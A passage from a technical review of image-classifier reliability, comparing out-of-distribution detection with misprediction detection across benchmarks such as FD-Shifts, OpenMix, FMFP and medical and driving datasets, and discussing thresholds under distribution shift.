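In Jaeger and colleagues' table, how near the new classes are to the training classes does not predict which method does best. Mahalanobis ranks first with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and with the two swapped, both of which they class as near pairs. On the convolutional network, Max-Logit ties for first with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. Mahalanobis falls behind MSP when the far dataset SVHN is OOD for either CIFAR dataset, and it comes last on the held-out classes of iWildCam. These results don't fit the paper's summary that OOD methods do best on far OOD and lose their advantage on near OOD, with Mahalanobis on SVHN as the only exception.

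Some of these leads are more reliable than others. In a separate check over five runs with CIFAR-10 as ID, Mahalanobis had a mean AUROC of 98.0% and MSP had 96.7%, and the runs varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the means were 91.1% and 89.0%, but the standard deviations were 7.9 and 5.0 points, so that lead could be due to chance. Two of the seven first places also came with Tiny ImageNet as OOD, and the transformer had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains Tiny ImageNet's classes.

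The paper's main result is that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across the whole range of tests, though several beat it on some. Deep Gamblers, which trains a classifier with an option to abstain, had an AURC (lower is better) of 4.08 on ID tissue images with the convolutional network, compared with 10.1 for plain MSP. On images from a new hospital, it did worse than MSP, at 218 compared with 143.

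The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, though, because Jaeger and colleagues count the better of two versions, plain MSP or MSP averaged over dropout runs, while a user has to choose one in advance. With the transformer at a new hospital, plain MSP had an AURC of 62.5 and the dropout version had 304, mainly because the dropout classifier was right only 61% of the time, compared with 83% for the plain one.

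FD-Shifts also reports less favourable results for mutual information than *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* did. With the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information ranked last of the 12 scores when either SVHN or Tiny ImageNet was the OOD dataset.

### The same networks, scored both ways

Zhu and colleagues looked more closely at popular OOD methods. They trained three kinds of network (ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each. They averaged the OOD detection results over six outside datasets, which included images of house numbers, textures and scenes.

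Max-Logit, as before, is the largest logit. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, log Σ exp(z_k). ODIN softens the softmax with a temperature and nudges each image towards its predicted class before scoring it. LogitNorm changes the training instead. Results for ResNet110, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC-f | CIFAR-10: AUROC-OOD | CIFAR-100: AUROC-f | CIFAR-100: AUROC-OOD |
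|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| ODIN | 79.5 | 91.1 | 69.0 | 76.6 |
| Energy | 84.7 | 91.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Max-Logit | 85.0 | 91.1 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| LogitNorm | 88.8 | 94.3 | 79.6 | 82.5 |

Every other method beats MSP at OOD detection and loses to it at misprediction detection. The methods in the first four rows use the same trained network, which makes the same mistakes, so their misprediction detection scores can be compared directly. On CIFAR-100, ODIN's AUROC-OOD is 2.3 points higher than MSP's but its AUROC-f is 16 points lower, so ODIN seems a much worse choice for anyone whose inputs are mostly in-distribution.

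The OOD gains may be overstated, because the six datasets include the resized version of LSUN, whose images carry the artificial noise described earlier, and none is a near-OOD set like those in OpenOOD.

The drop in performance varies a lot between networks. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations inside the network, lowered AUROC-f by 1 point on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but by 18 points on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues found the same general pattern on ImageNet with two ResNets.

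### Underconfidence in correct answers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse detection of mistakes to underconfidence. They argue that a method compresses the scores of ID images in order to score OOD images below them, which lowers the scores of correct predictions so they overlap more with those of mistakes. Their histograms show more overlap for these methods than for MSP. They connect this to the two tasks having different optimal rejection rules.

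Underconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Lowering every score by the same amount would leave the ranking alone, so correct predictions have to fall further than wrong ones. And ODIN, energy and Max-Logit leave the trained network as it was. For energy and Max-Logit, the problem is easier to see in the formulas. Suppose a cat-dog classifier produces these logits:

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP | Max-Logit | Energy |
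|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9.9 | 0.52 | 10 | 10.64 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |

The first image has strong evidence for both classes, so the two are almost equally likely. MSP ranks it below the second image, while Max-Logit and energy rank it far above. That may be sensible for OOD detection, because strong evidence for any known class suggests a familiar kind of image. But Max-Logit and energy discard the comparison between classes that helps distinguish a likely mistake from a safe answer. This fits the finding in *ImageNet-OOD* that Max-Logit moves misclassified photographs up the ranking.

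### Does better calibration help?

Calibration methods are meant to fix overconfidence, but better calibration does not necessarily make mistakes easier to find. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every prediction has an ECE of zero but an AUROC-f of 0.5, because identical scores cannot separate mistakes from correct predictions.

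Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several training methods known to improve calibration. Label smoothing trains the network to aim for slightly less than 100% on the correct class. On CIFAR-10, it lowered AUROC-f by 6 to 9 points on each of four networks. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered it by 2 to 4 points. Focal loss, which puts less weight on examples the network already classifies well, lowered it by at most 1.4 points.

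The effect of mixup depends on the threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, all four networks let through a smaller share of their mistakes with mixup than with ordinary training. On a ConvMixer, for example, the share was 37.6% instead of 42.3%. Mixup's lower AUROC-f must therefore come from other thresholds. A user who wants to keep nearly all the correct answers might reasonably prefer mixup despite its lower overall score.

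Temperature scaling does very little to help detect mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' later experiments, choosing the temperature on separate validation images lowered AUROC-f by 0.2 to 1.8 points across six combinations of network and dataset. Even when they chose it on the test images, which gives the method an unfair advantage, the gain was never more than 0.24 points.

They explain the gap between calibration and ranking by splitting a classifier's avoidable error into two parts. Calibration loss measures how far the stated confidence is from the average accuracy at that confidence. Grouping loss measures how much the true chances of being right vary among predictions with the same confidence. Label smoothing reduces calibration loss but, in their CIFAR-10 example, increases grouping loss because it discards information about which images were hard.

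A well-calibrated score can still be poor at separating correct predictions from mistakes. In FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues rescaled the Mahalanobis scores on iWildCam so that they could be read as probabilities. Their ECE was then 0.05, against 0.19 for MSP, though this comparison is unfair to MSP because its scores were not rescaled. Even so, the Mahalanobis scores had an AUROC-f, which measures how well a score separates correct predictions from mistakes, of only 68%, against 87% for MSP.

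Calibration and ranking do not have to conflict. Rabanser and Papernot found that calibration methods with access to the network's internal features could improve the ranking. Some training methods, including the one Zhu and colleagues propose, also improve both.

### Flat minima

Training a network searches for weights that make the loss small. At a flat minimum, the loss stays small when the weights change slightly, whereas at a sharp one it rises quickly. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a prediction that stays correct under small weight changes probably has a wide margin over the other classes, so a network at a flat minimum should separate correct answers from mistakes.

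They had another reason to try this. Late in ordinary training, AUROC-f fell from its peak while test accuracy kept rising, which they call "reliable overfitting". Stopping early would preserve the higher AUROC-f but leave accuracy lower.

Their method, FMFP, combines two existing techniques:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss L at the current weights θ, and take a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest: ε = ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖, where ρ sets the size of the step.
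2. Compute the gradient again at θ + ε, and use it to update the original weights: θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ + ε), where α is the learning rate. This steers training away from places where a small step makes things much worse.
3. In the later part of training, keep a running average of the weights, and use the average as the final network.

With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC-f rose from 90.1% to 94.1%, and the AURC (times 1,000) fell from 9.5 to 5.3. Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from better ranking. On CIFAR-100, AUROC-f rose from 84.9% to 87.4% and ECE fell from 15.0% to 2.3%. The AURC fell from 89 to 67, partly because the classifier was 2.3 points more accurate. The excess AURC fell from 50 to 35.

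FMFP had mixed effects on OOD detection. With MSP as the score, it improved AUROC-OOD by more than 3 points for all three networks trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it helped the WideResNet, but lowered AUROC-OOD from 74.2% to 72.9% for ResNet110 and from 76.8% to 71.3% for DenseNet. Zhu and colleagues get better OOD results with the energy score on the FMFP networks, for example 80.2% for ResNet110. But the misprediction results above are for MSP, and energy ranked mistakes badly on ordinary networks. The best results for the two tasks therefore come from different scores, even if they come from the same network.

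### Learning from outliers without losing the mistakes

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about outliers, can also make ordinary mistakes harder to detect. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried it with 300,000 outside images, and it lowered AUROC-f on CIFAR-100 by 1 to 2 points for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, AUROC-f barely fell for two of the three networks, but the share of mistakes the WideResNet accepted at the 95% threshold rose from 30% to 39%.

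They found that the network had become less confident in its correct predictions and had packed the images of each class more tightly in feature space, relative to the distance between classes. Tight clusters leave more room around them for OOD images. But a misclassified image often sits inside the cluster of the wrong class, and tighter packing makes the image harder to tell from the others in that cluster.

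OpenMix uses the same outside images in another way. It adds an extra "reject" class to the network and blends each outlier with an ordinary training image:

blended image = λ × training image + (1 − λ) × outlier

The labels are mixed in the same proportion as the images. With λ = 0.7, a picture made from a cat and an outlier is labelled 70% cat and 30% reject. Training therefore includes many examples that lie between a known class and everything else, and the network learns to assign them intermediate confidence. At test time it predicts only the original classes, with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the confidence score.

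The method needs both the reject class and blending. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, ordinary training had an AURC of 9.5 (lower is better). Adding only the reject class gave 9.6, and blending without a reject class gave 12.4. Using both lowered it to 6.3. Even random noise worked as the source of outliers, though real images worked better.

The same two papers give comparable figures for outlier exposure, OpenMix and flat minima on CIFAR-10, in percent:

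| Method | ResNet110: AUROC-f | ResNet110: AUROC-OOD | WideResNet: AUROC-f | WideResNet: AUROC-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.0 | 98.0 | 93.1 | 98.6 |
| OpenMix | 92.1 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| FMFP | 94.1 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 96.2 |

OpenMix and FMFP beat ordinary training on both OOD detection and misprediction detection, so a method can improve one without harming the other. Outlier exposure is still much better at OOD detection, and it could be a reasonable choice for someone who expects many OOD inputs and few ordinary mistakes.

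The comparison of OpenMix with plain MSP and FMFP is imperfect because OpenMix learns from 300,000 more images. It also makes the classifier more accurate, so its AUROC-f is measured on a different set of mistakes. On the WideResNet, however, the excess AURC fell from 3.9 to 1.9, so higher accuracy can't account for most of the gain. Combining OpenMix with FMFP detected mispredictions even better. With ResNet110, the combination had an AURC of 3.9, compared with 5.3 for FMFP alone.

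### Can mistakes stand in for unfamiliar inputs?

Some older work treats the two problems as much more closely related than these results suggest. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained a network to recognise when it was likely to be wrong, then used its confidence to detect OOD images.

They compare the training to an exam in which students can buy hints. Besides its class probabilities p, the network outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the correct answer y is mixed in according to how unsure the network is:

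p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

The loss is −log p′ for the correct class, plus a penalty of −λ log c for the hint. Suppose λ is 1 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. Without a hint, the loss is 1.61. Setting c to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.6 and lowers the total loss to 1.20. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the same hint raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. The network can therefore reduce its loss by using hints only on inputs it is likely to misclassify.

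This requires the network to make some mistakes during training. A large network may eventually classify every training image correctly, and DeVries and Taylor found that it then starts assigning low confidence to easy images. They crop, flip and partly cover the training images to keep some of them difficult.

"Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks" reports that a learned confidence score detected out-of-distribution (OOD) images better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) and ODIN in almost all tests. It also reports that misclassified in-distribution images can replace OOD images when choosing the detector's threshold. That would be very convenient, because a builder always has some misclassified images but rarely has the right OOD data.

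Jaeger and colleagues included this method in FD-Shifts, where its success seems to depend more on the dataset than on which of the two tests is used. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it had the best AURC of the 12 scores, both on ID images (by a tiny margin) and with SVHN as OOD. With CIFAR-100, it came last on both. It also came last on ID tissue images, with an AURC of 33.8 against 10.1 for MSP.

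Mistakes and outliers may not be interchangeable. The OpenMix paper points out that networks are typically more confident in their mistakes on ID images than in their predictions on OOD images. If so, ordinary outliers are poor training examples for catching mistakes, which is why OpenMix blends them with training images. Using a mistake detector to catch outliers is safer, because a confidence threshold high enough to reject most ID mistakes will also reject most OOD images if those score lower, although it may reject more correct predictions than necessary. It still misses unfamiliar inputs that the network labels with full confidence, such as the dogs that Li and colleagues' car-truck network classified as trucks.

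### Does the trade-off persist?

Paplhám and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods that compute scores from an already trained classifier. How well a method detected out-of-distribution inputs had almost no correlation with how well it identified avoidable errors.

If every gain on one task came with a loss on the other, the correlation would be strongly negative rather than near zero. With only 14 methods the estimate is rough, but it suggests that good OOD detection barely predicts good or bad misprediction detection. The severe losses of ODIN and the Mahalanobis score are then specific to those scores, and the results for FMFP and OpenMix on CIFAR-10 show that training differently can avoid such losses.

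## Would a perfect result on either test make a classifier safe to use?

Every score compared so far makes mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining risk comes from weak scores and how much from the tests themselves. We can separate the two by imagining a score that gets a perfect result on its test.

### A perfect OOD detector

A perfect OOD detector accepts every ID input and rejects every OOD one. A benchmark's labels show which inputs are which, so researchers can simulate this detector without building it and measure how well it would protect a user. Guérin and colleagues did this by counting how many of a classifier's errors the simulated detector would stop.

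The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distribution (ID) data and paired each with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Three of the nine contained new classes, and three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images. The last three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing the 27 pairings with two types of network gave 54 comparisons. Each comparison measured the detector's recall (the share of the classifier's errors that it rejects) and its precision (the share of its rejections that are errors).

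New classes are the best case for this detector, because every prediction on them is wrong and so every rejection is justified. Precision was therefore always 1. But the median recall over the 18 new-class comparisons was below 0.93, so in about half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them ordinary mistakes on ID images. Recall was lower for covariate shifts and adversarial images. Precision was lower too, because the networks still classified many of the altered images correctly and the detector rejected those predictions.

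That recall figure depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier with 94% accuracy receives 10,000 ID inputs and so makes 600 ordinary errors. A perfect detector of new classes misses all 600 and catches everything else:

| New-class inputs | Errors in total | Share of errors caught | Error rate without the detector | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,600 | 94% | 53% | 6% |
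| 1,000 | 1,600 | 62.5% | 14.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 700 | 14% | 7% | 6% |

The last column never changes because a perfect OOD detector brings the error rate back to what it was on the ordinary test set and can't lower it any further. The benefit depends on how many unfamiliar inputs arrive in use, which a benchmark doesn't measure because its mix comes from the sizes of the datasets its builders chose. It also depends on the classifier's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar inputs, a perfect detector would catch only 83% of the errors.

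The brightened CIFAR-10 photographs from the first section show the other cost. Suppose the network, which was wrong on 6.3% of the originals, receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 brightened copies, and the detector counts all the copies as OOD:

| Brightness factor | Correct answers rejected | Errors rejected | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,040 | 1,960 | 76% |
| 3 | 5,520 | 4,480 | 88% |
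| 4 | 3,790 | 6,210 | 91% |

At a brightness factor of 2, the detector rejects about four correct predictions for every wrong one. If the benchmark's builder had counted that brightness as in-distribution instead, a perfect detector would accept all 10,000 copies, including the 1,960 that the classifier gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues consider a definition that avoids this arbitrary choice, in which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user picks. But this definition depends on the classifier, and it applies to sets of images, not single ones. It could help a user notice that performance is slipping over time, but not decide whether to trust the next answer.

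In some applications, a perfect OOD detector would be easy to write. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict cancer patients' survival from CT scans. In one comparison, scans with 2 mm slices were ID and scans with 2.5 mm slices were OOD. The energy score had an average AUROC-OOD of only 41% over four comparisons of this kind. The scan's file records the slice thickness, so one line of code could separate the two groups without error. But that code would give every 2.5 mm scan the same score, whether the survival prediction was good or bad.

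### The wrong winner

OOD detection might still be a useful stand-in for comparing methods, if the methods that do well at it also do well at catching errors. Guérin and colleagues tested this with six methods: MSP, the energy score, ReAct combined with each of these, the Mahalanobis score, and Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the network's features for the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. They scored each method on the same 54 mixtures of ID and OOD images, once for rejecting OOD inputs and once for rejecting errors.

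The rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, and the benefit of ReAct was easiest to see on errors. (Zhu and colleagues found that ReAct made mistakes harder to detect, but they tested ID images only, whereas many of the errors here are on OOD images.)

The details of this comparison deserve some caution because most of the methods need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues used the one with the best F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall). A user couldn't find that threshold without labelled examples. The 54 comparisons also reuse three ID datasets and six trained networks, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Still, anyone who picked a method from the OOD results alone could easily have picked the wrong one for catching errors.

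The choice of goal also affects how to build a detector. For OOD detection, every training image counts as normal, including the ones the network gets wrong. For error detection, it makes little sense to treat those images as safe inputs. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes used by the Outside-the-Box detector. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images, the detector's average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision almost unchanged at 0.68.

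### A perfect misprediction detector

A perfect misprediction detector has the opposite weakness. With the right threshold, it stops all 600 ordinary mistakes in the earlier example, but it might accept every input from a new class, because its test includes no such inputs.

In that worst case, the error rate among the accepted answers would be about 1% with 100 new-class inputs, 9.6% with 1,000, and 52% with 10,000. The perfect OOD detector leaves an error rate of 6%, and the two are equal at 600 new-class inputs, which is also the number of ordinary mistakes. Choosing between them therefore requires a rough idea of how often unfamiliar inputs will turn up, which people often don't have.

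The obvious fix is to add OOD inputs to the misprediction test and measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones on all inputs. Guérin and colleagues recommend this, and FD-Shifts is a benchmark of this kind. A perfect detector would stop every error in the test, whatever the cause, but it would also accept every right answer, even if the classifier was right for a bad reason.

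### Right because of the ruler

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, looked for right answers of this kind in two collections of medical images. Some of the skin photographs included a ruler and some of the breast ultrasound scans had annotations, neither of which helps with the diagnosis. The researchers trained networks only on images without these artefacts, held out a tenth of the clean images as ID test data, and used the 250 photographs with rulers and 228 scans with annotations as OOD data. This is a covariate shift because the correct diagnoses are still among the network's classes.

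They also made a second version of each of the 478 OOD images, covering the ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. If the network was right about the original and wrong about the edited version, they took the artefact to be the only reason the original prediction was correct.

The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18, in percent, from a comparison of 16 scores. DICE is a logit-based score that ignores the less important weights in the last layer. The multi-branch version of the Mahalanobis score can combine distances from several layers.

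| Score | Rulers: AUROC-OOD | Rulers: AUROC-f | Annotations: AUROC-OOD | Annotations: AUROC-f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Max-Logit | 48.6 | 63.7 | 57.9 | 69.7 |
| DICE | 68.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 80.7 | 61.7 | 77.4 | 53.9 |

MSP failed to distinguish photographs with rulers from photographs without them, while the Mahalanobis score did fairly well. MSP was better at detecting errors, most clearly on the ultrasound scans, where the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance. On the skin photographs, MSP's AUROC-f was only 2 points higher. DICE had the best AUROC-f in both cases, but Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on the OOD data, so its figures are an upper bound. The clean test sets were also small, with about 140 photographs and 55 scans.

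Logit-based scores depend on the network being less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Here the artefact sometimes increased the network's confidence, which was then as high as on clean images. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that a ruler can resemble a pattern the network learned to associate with a diagnosis. They also cite a proof that ReLU networks, a very common type, can be highly confident about inputs far from the training data.

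They then used the scores to filter the predictions of a second network, VGG16, with thresholds based on the clean test images:

- MSP alone made the accepted predictions more accurate but hardly reduced the proportion of OOD images. Among the OOD images that passed, the share that were right only because of the artefact went up.
- The Mahalanobis score alone removed more of the OOD images, but the accepted predictions could be less accurate than with no filter at all.
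- Using the Mahalanobis score first and MSP second left predictions that were more accurate and less often influenced by artefacts. It also rejected more predictions than either filter alone.

Anthony and Kamnitsas think the extra rejections are worth it and recommend using both families of scores. Li and colleagues got little benefit from summing two such scores, but they measured only OOD detection. The two-stage filter uses each score for a different purpose. It also needs two thresholds, so the AUROC of a single score can't describe how well the filter works.

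AUROC-f counts a prediction as a success even if it is right only because of a ruler in the image, and it rewards MSP for ranking that prediction highly. This can matter when the classifier is used somewhere else. Suppose a classifier calls every lesion next to a ruler suspicious. It might be right 90 times out of 100 at a clinic that brings out the ruler only for worrying lesions, but 30 times out of 100, with the same confidence, at a clinic that measures every lesion. A detector that correctly accepted those 90 answers at the first clinic may well accept similar images at the second.

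A changed prediction doesn't prove that the network relied on the artefact, though. If the network scored two classes almost equally, covering any part of the image might change its prediction, and sometimes the original prediction would have been right by luck. Covering a patch of ordinary skin instead would show how often the prediction changes even when the artefact stays visible.

The first stage of the filter is also less dependable than these results suggest. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, a later paper with both of the same authors, tested detection on skin photographs with ink marks. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC-OOD of 77% for red ink, which looks like the lesions, but only 64% for green, purple and black ink, where MSP reached 69%. Two of these harder-to-detect colours still reduced the classifier's accuracy, purple by 20 points and black by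 9. Across the ink colours, the drop in accuracy was only weakly correlated with ease of detection (r = 0.39), though this is a very rough estimate because it is based on four colours.

OOD detection can't help if the misleading feature was in the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. The markers differed between hospitals, and so did the rate of pneumonia. New X-rays from the same hospitals would be in-distribution, and the markers would still help the classifier get the right answer. A perfect OOD detector would accept all of these images, and a perfect misprediction detector would accept all the right answers.

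Doctors could try to catch such cases by looking at saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* checked whether the highlighted areas fell on the chest, in 303,768 decisions by each of two networks at three sites. Adding this information to a confidence-based detector fitted at the training hospital never raised AUROC-f by more than about 0.01, and at the Vietnamese site it made the detector worse for one network. After adjusting for confidence, maps focused on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital, but with correct answers in Vietnam. The study looked for wrong answers, so it doesn't directly test whether the maps can expose right answers reached for bad reasons. But even a map focused on the chest can highlight something irrelevant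 there.

### Should failure detection replace OOD detection?

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging these methods by OOD detection, which they see as only a proxy for catching errors. They consider the proxy unnecessary because errors are easy to measure directly. The datasets have labels, so anyone can run the classifier and see which predictions are wrong. Their argument is hard to dispute if the purpose is to decide whether to use a classifier's answer.

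Detectors may still have reason to take unfamiliarity into account. Three of that paper's four authors later worked on *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which treats the two kinds of detector as complementary. It studies a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The network counts as wrong if it misses the runway or places it badly.

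Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor ignores the network and compares four properties of the picture, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with the training images. Their error monitor checks whether the network's outputs resemble those from its correct detections in training. All the figures below are percentages of the test images:

| Test images | Network wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: right answers rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: right answers rejected |
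|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

On ordinary images, the two monitors catch about the same number of errors, but the error monitor rejects less than half as many correct answers. In heavy fog and noise, the OOD monitor catches far more errors because it rejects almost every image. With heavy noise it rejects all of them, which is sensible when the network is wrong on 82%. In heavy fog it rejects 95% of the images, although the network is right on most of them. Neither monitor does well on the frosted blur.

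A third monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the designers planned for. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors on ordinary images, but they also rejected correct answers on 31% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this rate too high for a safety-critical system.

This experiment supports using unfamiliarity as one way to catch errors. Dario and colleagues judged all three monitors by the errors they caught, so the result doesn't undermine the case for judging detectors that way. They also tried only one fairly simple method of error monitoring, so the experiment can't show that error monitors in general fail on corrupted images.

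The stronger objection is that some people want to find unfamiliar inputs for their own sake. *ImageNet-OOD* says that detecting new classes is useful for data collection and for continual learning, in which a classifier keeps acquiring new classes. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, points out that a vast number of insect species are still undocumented. Suppose a classifier of known insect species makes 600 ordinary mistakes and also receives 100 photographs of new species. A perfect OOD detector would flag only those 100 photographs, whereas a perfect error detector would flag all 700 inputs, and an entomologist would have to search them for the new species.

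AUROC-OOD measures what the user wants here. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 98.4% on a benchmark of insect species, with 95.2% accuracy on the known ones. New species often resemble a particular known species, so classifiers confidently mislabel them. The method therefore uses extra species in training to learn a separate boundary around each known species, instead of treating everything unknown as one class.

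Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe under stated operating conditions. The argument no longer applies outside those conditions. One of their examples is a car designed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The car's classifier might happen to read the sign correctly, and a perfect error detector would then raise no alarm. Safety engineers would still want to know that the car had left the conditions they tested, because they have no evidence about how it will handle the next sign.

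## Do a good ranking and its threshold hold up when the data change?

People who use a classifier usually choose a confidence threshold on ID data and then keep it. The classifier may later receive inputs unlike those in its tests, as when a European car encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Under a covariate shift, the confidence score could in principle keep working, but it may stop ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Even if it ranks them as well as before, the threshold may let through many more errors than in testing.

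### Same ranking, different error rate

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 ID photographs right, and its confidence score takes only three values:

| Score | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 720 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 135 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 45 | 60 |

The AUROC-f is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts 730 predictions, of which 10 are wrong.

Suppose the classifier is then given 1,000 blurred photographs and gets only 600 right. As before, 80% of the right predictions score 0.85, and the other shares in each column also stay the same. AUROC-f doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the number of mistakes. But the system now accepts 480 right predictions and 40 wrong ones. If the blur also raises every score by 0.1, the ranking stays the same, but the predictions that would have scored 0.75 also pass the threshold.

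| Photographs | AUROC-f | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.89 | 73% | 1.4% |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 52% | 7.7% |
| Blurred, with higher scores | 0.89 | 73% | 21.9% |

A new threshold of 0.9 would offset the rise in the scores and bring the last row back to 7.7%, but no threshold would bring it back to 1.4%. Coverage is the same in the first and last rows, so someone who monitored only how many predictions the system accepts would not notice the difference between them.

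The exact probability of being right, which Chow's rule uses, would not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common an input is. If the system accepted only predictions that were at least 95% likely to be right, at most 5% of them would be wrong on average, whatever mix of inputs arrived. Real scores are estimates, and predictions with the same score can be right more often on some inputs than on others. In the example without the rise in scores, predictions with a score of 0.85 are right 98.6% of the time on sharp photographs and 92.3% of the time on blurred ones.

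### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested which data to use for choosing a threshold when the aim is to reject wrong predictions. They combined three ID datasets, two networks and four scores (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box) into 24 detectors. Each detector faced nine threats, one at a time: three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks. For each threat they chose the threshold on one of four sets:

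- ID images only
- ID images and examples of the threat itself
- ID images and examples of the other eight threats
- ID images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested the threshold on fresh ID images and fresh examples of the threat.

They first chose the threshold that maximised F1, but in 116 of 864 experiments the detector then rejected everything. They therefore balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions before computing F1, and also tried the g-mean, the square root of (share of wrong predictions rejected × share of right predictions accepted).

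Thresholds worked best when the builder had examples of the threat itself. Adding examples of the other eight threats made these thresholds worse. When the builder already had examples of those eight, adding examples of the threat itself made no significant difference, apparently because they were too small a part of the set.

When no examples of the coming threat were available, adding examples of other threats helped thresholds optimised for balanced F1 and hurt those optimised for the g-mean. Dang and colleagues compared the better option for each measure and recommend optimising the g-mean on ID data alone. In the final test, this gave better g-means (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰) and similar F1 scores. The g-mean advantage is partly expected, since only these thresholds were optimised for that measure. The similar F1 scores are better evidence, because F1 should have favoured the other thresholds.

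A varied collection of threats can lead to a poor choice of threshold. In one example, the collection contained heavily altered images that the network still classified correctly and barely altered ones that it misclassified, so the scores of both correctly classified and misclassified images spread out. The threshold chosen using balanced F1 then rejected too many images, and the one chosen using the g-mean accepted too many.

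These comparisons rank the four choices but don't show how many extra errors a user would face. They also pool the three kinds of threat, so the ranking may differ for covariate shifts alone. Still, Dang and colleagues conclude that results obtained when the threshold data include the threat being tested may not represent performance against unforeseen threats.

### A threshold in the rain

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, applied thresholds set in one driving condition to another. Four networks process every laser scan, detecting cars and drawing a box around each one. A detection is wrong if it doesn't match a real car closely enough. The system scores each detection by either the networks' average confidence or how well their boxes overlap. The table shows three of the changes in driving condition, with one of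 the two scores for each. KITTI and nuScenes are driving datasets.

| Change | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather to rain (nuScenes) | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| Near to far cars (KITTI) | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

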